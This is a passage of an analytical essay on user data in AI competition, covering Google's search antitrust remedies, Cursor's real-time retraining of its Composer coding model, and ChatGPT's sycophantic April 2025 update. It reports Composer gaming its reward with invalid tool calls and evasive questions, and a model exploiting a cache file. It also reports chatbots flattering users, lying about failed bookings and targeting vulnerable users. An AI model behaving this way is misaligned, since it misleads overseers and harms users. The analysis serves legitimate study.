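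Google objected that sharing its data would discourage innovation, since competitors could wait for the data and Google would keep less of the benefit of its own work. The court replied that Google earns most of its money from search advertising, so it has to keep improving its search engine. The court also limited the number of disclosures, partly to prevent free riding.

Generative AI companies may qualify as competitors, because people now ask chatbots questions they once typed into a search engine. Chatbots also look up current information in search indexes, so a better index can improve their answers. OpenAI's Nick Turley testified that a bit more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on long-tail queries.

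However, the court did not require Google to share the data it uses to train Gemini, its family of language models. Google had considered using search clicks in pretraining and decided the benefit did not justify it. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies did not use such data for pretraining either. Google's search team does use some search data in post-training, for the model that writes the AI summaries above search results, but the plaintiffs never established what kind of data it was or how much it mattered. The court also found that the Gemini app had no distinct advantage over other chatbots in factual accuracy. If clicks on web links were very valuable for training a chatbot, Gemini should have had an advantage, because Google has the most clicks.

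The US District Court for the District of Columbia settled the details in its final judgment in December 2025. An AI product counts if one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide range of topics from publicly available information. Qualified competitors must renew their status every year, so that a company can't collect the data and then give up its plans to compete. The court expected renewal to be easy for Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI.

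The data-sharing order has critics on both sides. A commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute argued that the court had cut back the plaintiffs' proposals so far that they might no longer work. The think tank ITIF welcomed the refusal to break up Google, but its *Breakdown Not Breakup* (2025) suggested that the court's reasoning on data sharing had failed.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, the antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse the decision that let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October, Google asked the court to throw out the monopoly ruling (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ,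 Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The two sides are still arguing in the lower court over how to carry out the remedies, and Google has complained that the enforcers want measures that go beyond the court's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

We can't tell from the case whether Google pays for default placement to get data or to get revenue. Allcott and colleagues cite a figure of $26 billion a year for these payments, but each search they bring in gives Google both a chance to show an ad and a record of what the user clicked. The District Court found that Google keeps large amounts of user data because the data is worth more than the considerable cost of storing it. That is good evidence that Google values the data, but nothing in the case shows that Google relaxed a safety measure to get more.

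### The case against data advantages

Some writers doubt that data protects companies from competitors in any industry. In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (2019), Martin Casado and Peter Lauten of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argue that as a company's collection grows, new data becomes more expensive to find and adds less, so competitors can catch up. A company building a customer service chatbot, for example, can quickly collect the most common questions, but each further question is rarer and costs more to cover. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that is often critical of antitrust intervention, also argues that data advantages are usually weak.

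The measurements from search support part of the sceptics' argument. Returns did diminish, and Cliqz matched Google on popular queries with a fraction of its own small collection. But the argument fits rare queries least well, because a start-up has to pay to collect them, whereas Google receives them free from its users. The rising cost of collecting more data, which makes it a poor investment for a start-up, can therefore protect a company that already has the users.

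The sceptics can also point to chatbots, which became a threat to Google without access to its search logs. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, told the District Court that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of AI chatbots. Cue thought AI companies had a better chance of competing with Google than existing search engines did. A new technology can evidently make an old store of data less important. But conversations with chatbots may still be valuable to the companies collecting them, because they bear directly on the new product.

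A good product without much data can fail for reasons other than its lack of data. Neeva, a search engine built on AI, left the market because too few people came across it. Its failure and the experiment in which people tried Bing and stayed both suggest that defaults and habits may protect a company more than its data does.

### From clicks to conversations

Some of the findings about search probably apply to chatbots. People ask chatbots many unusual questions too, so more usage data may help most with requests that a company rarely sees. Each addition of data is also likely to help less than the one before. And if users barely react when search results get worse, they may not notice a modest improvement in a chatbot either. Chatbot users may be more sensitive to quality, though, and we can't tell from the search experiments whether they are.

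The signals are much less alike. Clicking is part of using a search engine, so it takes no extra effort, and the company learns which of about ten results looked best to the user. Since many people see similar results for the same query, the company can simply count their clicks. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and most people read it without reacting, as Meta found with its hearts.

Even when people do react, their reactions are hard to interpret. A thumbs-up on a page of advice about a boiler doesn't show whether the user liked the diagnosis, the tone or the reassurance that the repair would be cheap. A reward model trained on such reactions can learn to reward flattery as well as good answers. Clicks have a milder version of this problem, since an attractive headline can lead to a useless page, but a quick return to the results often shows that the page didn't help.

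Search data is therefore a poor guide to the value of a conversation. A company could learn more from a long answer than from a click, but less of that information is clear. Programming is closer to search in this respect, because a programmer usually either keeps a suggested change or removes it.

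## Cursor's coding agent: retraining on user behaviour every five hours

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can read a project's files, change them and run commands. Its developer has retrained its own model, Composer, on programmers' reactions to the agent's changes as often as every five hours. This is the clearest published example of a fast data flywheel in a language model.

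Cursor was an independent company when it built this loop. In August 2026 it announced that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops the Grok language models, had completed its purchase of Cursor. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November.

### From an edit to a new version

Reinforcement learning for coding usually takes place in simulation. The developer gives the model a copy of a software project and a task, lets it work, and rewards it if, for example, the finished program passes its tests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Cursor therefore added a second kind of training, real-time RL, which learns from people as they use the product. Each cycle runs as follows:

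1. Cursor releases a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Cursor converts the responses into reward signals.
4. Cursor updates the model with these signals.
5. Cursor runs automated tests, including its own set of coding tasks, CursorBench, to check that the new version is not significantly worse.
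6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

Because Cursor retrains so quickly, the feedback comes from users of the same version of the model that it is training, or nearly the same one. Feedback on an older version makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The feedback is also noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions. This gives large companies an advantage, since a company with few users could not collect billions of tokens in a few hours.

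Cursor has not published its exact reward. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model did.

### How much the model improved

Cursor used an A/B test to measure the effect of real-time RL on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting time fell 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting levels. If the changes are relative and 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, about 18 more per thousand would now stay. If one request in ten had drawn a dissatisfied follow-up, there would be about three fewer per thousand requests.

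Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its autocomplete model, which suggests code as a programmer types. In a 2025 post, Cursor reported that the retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (1% more) but had fewer bad ones to dismiss. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before the retraining, the number of unwanted ones would have dropped from 70 to about 49.

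These improvements are real but probably too small to decide which coding tool wins the market. In the search experiments, few people seemed to leave Bing even when its results came in reverse order. Programmers may be more sensitive, because they have to fix a bad edit themselves. Repeated gains could also add up, although the A/B test does not show that every five-hour cycle adds as much. The gains are also limited, because if 80% of edits survived at the start, ten successive gains of 2.28% would bring that share to 100%.

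Differences between models are easier to notice. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) gives CursorBench scores of 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 61.3% for Composer 2. In July 2026, Cursor listed Composer 2.5 at 63.2% on a later version of the benchmark, with an average cost of $0.55 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 64.3% at $4.37, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 72.9% at $18.02. Benchmark scores and surviving edits measure different things, but a programmer would surely notice the eightfold price difference between Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.5 before an extra 18 surviving edits per thousand.

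Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, with a proposed end date of 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Losing OpenAI's models would give anyone who used Cursor mainly for them a much stronger reason to leave than a small change in Composer's quality would.

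### How the model gamed its reward

A model can earn reward by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a difficult task. An honest attempt scores −0.6 points on average, while an invalid tool call scores zero because Cursor discards the example. The model therefore learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by counting those calls as failures.

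In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so a response without an edit could not lose points for bad code. Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor does want the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward did not increasingly discourage questions as they became more frequent. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward function.

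Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real-time RL than in simulation, because real users have work to finish and will object. This is convincing for an agent that stops writing code, but less so for faults that users don't notice quickly. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security hole in that edit might stay hidden for months. Still, because flattery alone won't make a program run, an edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, the kind of signal that helped make ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025.

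### Whether the loop penalises a justified pause

Suppose a programmer asks the agent to reorganise a customer database, and the agent stops to ask whether there is a backup. The programmer may reply irritably, which looks like dissatisfaction, and the agent has made no edit for the programmer to keep. If the question prevents a disaster, that benefit does not appear in the data. A reward based on uninterrupted work could therefore teach an agent to skip justified warnings, questions and refusals.

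The correction for needless questions could have the same effect if it did not take the stakes into account. As an invented example, suppose a surviving edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 3, and a question loses none. The agent then scores best by asking whenever an edit has less than a 75% chance of surviving. If Cursor deducted 1 point per question, the cutoff would fall to 50%. That would be sensible for changing the colour of a button. But if a mistake would destroy the customer's records, a harm equivalent to losing 100 points, the agent should ask unless it is at least 98% sure. If the reward deducted only 3 points for every bad edit, the agent would still score best by going ahead whenever it was more than 50% sure. Cursor has not published the details of its correction.

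Training on user signals can also make a model more restrained. Tab made fewer suggestions after training on users' reactions, because unwanted suggestions annoy users, who dismiss them. An agent that edits files when someone has only asked a question would probably annoy people too. Restraint is harder to learn from user signals when a pause protects the user, or somebody else, from a harm the user does not expect.

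It is unclear whether anyone has measured this effect in a coding agent. None of the three results from Cursor's A/B test distinguishes justified pauses from needless ones. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes tests of whether the agent edits code when it shouldn't and how it handles interruptions, but its main text includes no test of whether the agent stops before a destructive or harmful action. Meta's experiment with hearts gives some indirect evidence, since its reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. A direct test would give successive versions of Composer the same dangerous requests and count how often each version stopped.

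Such a test would need to compare each new version with a fixed baseline, because the cycle is so short. About 33 five-hour cycles fit into a week. If each version gave 0.5% fewer justified warnings than the one before, comparing consecutive versions might never reveal the decline, but justified warnings would fall by about 15% over the week.

Training without user data can push in the same direction. In its simulated training, Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort, which the technical report gives as:

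penalty = [(1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)]

Here *x* combines the number of tool calls, the number of turns and the amount of text, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. The penalty is meant to make the agent quick on easy tasks and let it think longer on hard ones. With *k* at 1 and *q* at 0.5, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 points to the penalty and the hundredth adds 0.10. An extra safety check therefore adds the most to the penalty on very short tasks, which can include deleting a database. Other rewards may outweigh this penalty, but it applies however users react.

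Benchmarks can also penalize refusals. When Cursor ran Terminal-Bench, a public test, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor scored each refusal as zero. A developer that wants a high score on such a test has a reason to reduce refusals even if it never trains on user data.

### Substitutes for user data

Most of Composer's ability came from sources other than retraining on user behaviour. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench. Cursor raised this to 61.3% by training the model further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then applying reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions.

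Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the next version kept the same base model but used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In some of these tasks, an agent removes a feature from a working program that has a large set of tests, and the model in training must rebuild it. The tests show whether it succeeded. This provides a clear reward without any users, but the model can find shortcuts. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. Cursor found the problem with automated monitoring.

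Simulation also has practical advantages. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides computing infrastructure for Cursor, said that a model can attempt a simulated task 16 or 128 times, so the developer can compare good and bad attempts at the same problem. With a real user, the model gets one attempt, and a strange result spoils that person's work. Cassano called real-time RL "pretty inefficient" at present, and said a model has to be good before people will use it enough to provide feedback. Dzhulgakov compared real-time RL to the cherry on top of a cake. Cassano's modest assessment is more credible because Cursor would benefit from a reputation for having uniquely valuable data.

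Nor did Cursor's data keep competitors away. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, presented a model from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It started from a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7, and beat Composer 2.5 on all three of the benchmarks they reported:

| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 Code | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | 42.3% | 30.1% | 25.6% |
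| Terminal-Bench | 81.5% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |

Cognition created FrontierCode, so that comparison may favour its own model. But Kimi K2.7 Code also beat Composer 2.5 on two of the three benchmarks before Cognition trained it further. A better open model could apparently make up for whatever Cursor had learned from its users, at least on tests like these.

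However, benchmarks probably understate what users contribute. Cursor says that existing benchmarks do not capture communication style well, or how much effort a model puts into a task, and users' reactions may be especially informative about both. User data may also have helped with more than real-time RL. Cassano agreed when the interviewer suggested that Cursor's position gave it enough code to train at almost the scale of pretraining.

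Cursor has since moved towards larger models and more computing power. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceX's AI unit had trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor. By November the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and no longer listed Composer. The model on offer was Grok 4.7. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), it has a larger base model than its predecessor and had a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks. Grok 4.8 entered reinforcement learning in November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Cornelißen's *Cursor wird Grok Build* (2026) noted that programmers can still choose other companies' models in the renamed editor. They can therefore stop using Grok without leaving the product.

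### The demand for coding sessions

SpaceX may still have paid a great deal for Cursor's data. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, by the research firm Sacra, puts the price at $60 billion and argues that SpaceX gained a huge dataset of developers' edits, which it needed to build a competitive coding model. SpaceX also gained customers, engineers and a popular product, so the price does not show how much the data alone was worth.

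Sacra estimated Cursor's annualised revenue at $4 billion and its gross margin at about −20%. At those rates, Cursor would spend about $4.8 billion a year to serve its customers. The margin *m* in the earlier calculation of what a lost user costs would then be negative, and keeping an average user would make sense only if the user's data or future payments made up the difference. Cursor could have accepted this loss to collect data, or to gain market share while it developed cheaper models.

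Cursor's real-time RL depended on how many users left Privacy Mode off. Under the terms Cursor described in 2025, switching the mode on barred the company from training on a user's code. With it off, Cursor could train on prompts, code snippets and editing actions. A stricter default would have reduced this data without making the product any worse for the person using it.

After the purchase, customers had new reasons to ask where their code might go. In August, Constantin's *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (2026) reported that Cursor had switched on a new code-hosting service for paid plans without publishing data terms for it. According to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, the investigation arose from a potential problem that engineers found in the weeks before the launch of Grok Bot,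 a personal AI agent that Cursor was developing. The investigation shows that Cursor's staff considered the possibility serious enough to check, but it does not establish that SpaceX trained on confidential data.

Competitors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also want coding sessions. In March 2026, GitHub, Microsoft's code host, announced that it would begin training on interactions with its coding assistant, Copilot, in April. The change covered the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out, and exempted the Business and Enterprise plans. Since Pro and Pro+ users pay, GitHub risked losing some revenue to gain data. That fits the data motive better than the revenue motive, although GitHub relaxed a privacy default rather than a limit on what its assistant would do.

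## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: user approval as a training reward

In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, received an update that made it sycophantic. The problem was that someone who asks a chatbot about a business plan or a family quarrel may never learn that the advice was poor, and may even prefer it because it is flattering. A programmer who keeps a bad edit, by contrast, usually finds out when the program fails.

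### Training on side-by-side choices

ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same request and asks the user to pick one. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT showed these comparisons millions of times a day and that OpenAI used the choices to train GPT-4o. Insiders called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

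The usual way to learn from such choices is to train a reward model that gives every answer a score. The gap between two scores should predict how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

If people choose answer A three times out of four, the reward model should score it about 1.1 points higher than B.

Side-by-side choices are more informative than the hearts Meta used because both answers respond to the same request, so a user who picks one is judging the answer and not just enjoying the topic. These choices are also far more plentiful than hearts, but users give both kinds of feedback before they have acted on the advice.

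According to the Journal, prerelease versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but the model did very well with users. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that a series of updates in early 2025 increased the use of ChatGPT, though it gives no figure. The investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

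The same updates made ChatGPT behave more like a friend and confidant. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who believed the chatbot understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked several colleagues to look into it.

Some staff had worried about this kind of attachment for years. Around 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked an earlier model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic.

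### The release of HH

OpenAI once paid little attention to how often people used its products. When it hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, some employees asked why usage mattered, according to Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared those in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

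The April 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improvements to memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI said its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI did not disclose how much weight each signal had.

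OpenAI already used user signals in training before the April update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, the company described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the ways it taught models to apply the Model Spec. The update seems to have given users' approval a more direct or stronger influence on the reward.

OpenAI's automated tests of HH generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help. They also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not yet made this research part of its release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

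The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding the problem. OpenAI judged A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those clicks will also do better in a test that counts them. Usage patterns are not an independent check either, because approval and continued use tend to go together. Han and colleagues found this for both thumbs-up clicks and hearts.

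The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, called Model Behavior, did notice the problem when it tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought the model felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI described a weaker warning. It said some testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing. Either way, the people who decided on the launch knew that experienced testers had doubts.

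OpenAI had to choose between those doubts and the favourable numbers. It launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. Altman announced that it had improved "intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, collected more serious reports. ChatGPT endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. Another user said that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT insisted they were a divine messenger.

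By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation), which was quicker than replacing the model. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, known as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its responses as more balanced, but Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it kept GG because that version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left some of it in a product that 500 million people used each week.

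### How an extra reward changes which answer wins

An invented example shows how a new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose a tenant whose boiler has been broken for two weeks tells ChatGPT that they plan to stop paying rent, and asks what it thinks. One possible answer warns that this could lead to eviction and suggests safer steps. Another praises the tenant for finally standing up to the landlord. The primary reward favours the candid answer, and the approval reward, which predicts thumbs-up clicks, favours the flattering one:

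| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Approval reward | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total with approval weighted at 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Total with approval weighted at 1 | 1.30 | 1.40 |

The primary reward has a weight of 1 in both totals. The flattering answer wins once the weight on approval passes 0.8.

Now suppose that approval enters through two signals, each with a weight of 0.5 and each giving the scores in the table. With either signal alone, the candid answer scores higher, 1.10 to 0.95, but with both, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.40 to 1.30. Changes that look harmless one at a time can together favor flattery, which is what OpenAI thought had happened with HH.

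Training does not simply pick the winning answer, because it shifts how often the model gives each one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this for an idealised version of reinforcement learning. If there are only two possible answers, their result reduces to:

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is the flattering answer's total reward minus the candid one's, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose β is 10 and the model flatters the tenant 20% of the time before training, which makes the odds 0.25. With approval weighted at 0.5, the gap is −0.15 and training reduces flattery to about 5%. With approval weighted at 1, the gap is 0.1 and training raises flattery to about 40%. If β is 30, the same gap raises it to 83%.

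Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models score wrong answers above correct ones. They took questions in which the user suggests something false or objects to the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Publicly available reward models gave agreement a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On the questions where agreement had scored higher, sycophancy rose as the number of answers increased. On the others it fell, so optimising for people's preferences makes a model more truthful when people tend to prefer the truth.

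They suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. A user who believes something false is likely to prefer the answer that agrees, whereas a separate rater may not share the belief. If their suspicion is correct, thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side choices in ChatGPT are riskier training data than ratings from paid strangers, because ChatGPT's users always rate answers to their own questions.

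Based on the mathematics, a developer could also limit flattery by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a user's mistake. In the tenant's case, with approval weighted at 1, a penalty of 0.1 would keep flattery at 20%, and the developer could still use the approval signal for everything else. But agreement is hard to detect reliably, since an answer can endorse a bad plan just by helping with it. A model trained to earn reward may also learn forms of agreement that go undetected.

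Sycophancy also has sources other than user approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. Models fresh from pretraining already shifted towards a wrong answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source, but they mostly kept their answers when the user objected. After post-training, every version gave way to objections more often, including those that had only learned to imitate example answers and had no training on preferences. A chatbot would therefore probably still be somewhat sycophantic if its developer ignored thumbs-up clicks.

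### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

OpenAI made several changes at once, so the April update doesn't show the effect of training on user feedback alone. An experiment published some months earlier isolated that effect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models, recorded whether each user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, trained the model on these reactions and repeated the cycle.

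The conversations covered four kinds of situation, and the model learned a different way to please users in each. When a ticket booking failed with an error the user could not see, it learned to say that the booking had gone through. It learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It left out the drawbacks when users were undecided about doing something harmful, and it agreed with political opinions however extreme. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

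In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy-like conversations with only 2% of users doing so, while the rest gave a thumbs-up to sound advice. The model learned to identify the vulnerable 2% from their background details. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly with everyone else. The same happened when the descriptions did not state that the vulnerable users were gullible.

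A model usually has no information about the individual paid rater, so it can only learn to please raters in general. A chatbot with memory may have a lot of information about the person clicking thumbs-up, which it can use to please that user. This makes HH's combination of stronger feedback and better memory a plausible cause for concern, although OpenAI did not find that memory generally increased sycophancy.

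Williams and colleagues found that standard precautions worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about the error and began to talk users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original.

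Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. Their experiment shows that a model will find and exploit rewards for harmful behavior if they exist, but it cannot show how common such rewards are among real people, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward particular kinds of harm. The results also cast doubt on part of OpenAI's remedy, which was to add tests for sycophancy before each release. Such tests would probably have caught HH, whose flattery was obvious within a day of use, but they might miss a model that flattered only a few susceptible people.

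### Why users preferred the flattering version

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how sycophantic existing models were before studying how real people reacted to sycophancy. Across 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In a set of 2,000 posts where members of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

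Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people each described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots, both versions of GPT-4o. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite.

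After the live conversations, people who talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher, or about 0.6 points. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the difference in rated quality was 15%. Friendlier wording did not significantly change how people judged the dispute, so making the chatbot sound less warm would not solve the problem.

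These results fit the A/B test of HH, which users liked more and returned to more often. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do after a single session, not whether they came back. The second chatbot also disapproved of everything the user had done, so some of the 13% may reflect people's dislike of criticism rather than an attraction to flattery. The researchers tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as support.

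OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use can be a bad sign. In late 2024, it worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study with 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may use it more. But it makes a rise in daily use hard to interpret, because the rise could come from people who find the chatbot useful or from people who are becoming dependent on it.

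### A testing failure or a pursuit of engagement

OpenAI presented the episode mainly as a failure of testing. The company had no measure of sycophancy and gave too little weight to its testers' impressions. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to let volunteers try some updates before release. In its first statement, it also admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

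Critics attribute the failure to OpenAI optimising for engagement. In a brief, Georgetown Law argued that the company had put immediate gratification ahead of possible harm. It noted that OpenAI had dissolved a safety team in 2024 and, according to the Financial Times, had cut the time and resources for safety testing about two weeks before the update. These cuts are evidence of the company's priorities, but they probably did not cause the failure, because more testing for malicious use would not have revealed that the model flattered ordinary users. The brief is more persuasive in criticising OpenAI's lack of disclosure. By July 2025, the company had published no technical details of its fixes, and outsiders could not check whether they worked.

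A missing test made it easier to launch HH, but does not explain why OpenAI did so. The company's Model Spec already named sycophancy as a fault, and the people whose job was to judge the model's tone had objected to HH. OpenAI released it because users liked it, trusting a measure of approval over expert judgement at a time when getting users to return daily had become a central goal.

The evidence that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic chatbot is weaker. It withdrew HH within days, although the A/B test had suggested that HH would bring people back more often. It kept GG because GG performed better in mathematics, science and coding, which have little to do with flattery. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company tracks whether users return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That measure is reasonable for a search engine or a code editor, but relying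 on it can reward the wrong behavior in a chatbot that people consult about their marriages and their health. OpenAI said that deeply personal advice had been much less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus.

Users also forced the correction, and OpenAI later thanked those who had spoken up. Unlike El and Zou's simulated customers, ChatGPT's users could post their conversations, and within a day it was clear that the chatbot was flattering everyone. Participants in the A/B test had each seen only their own conversations. Flattery may lose much of its appeal once people can see that everybody gets it. Cheng and colleagues similarly suggested that users' preferences may shift when sycophancy becomes visible.

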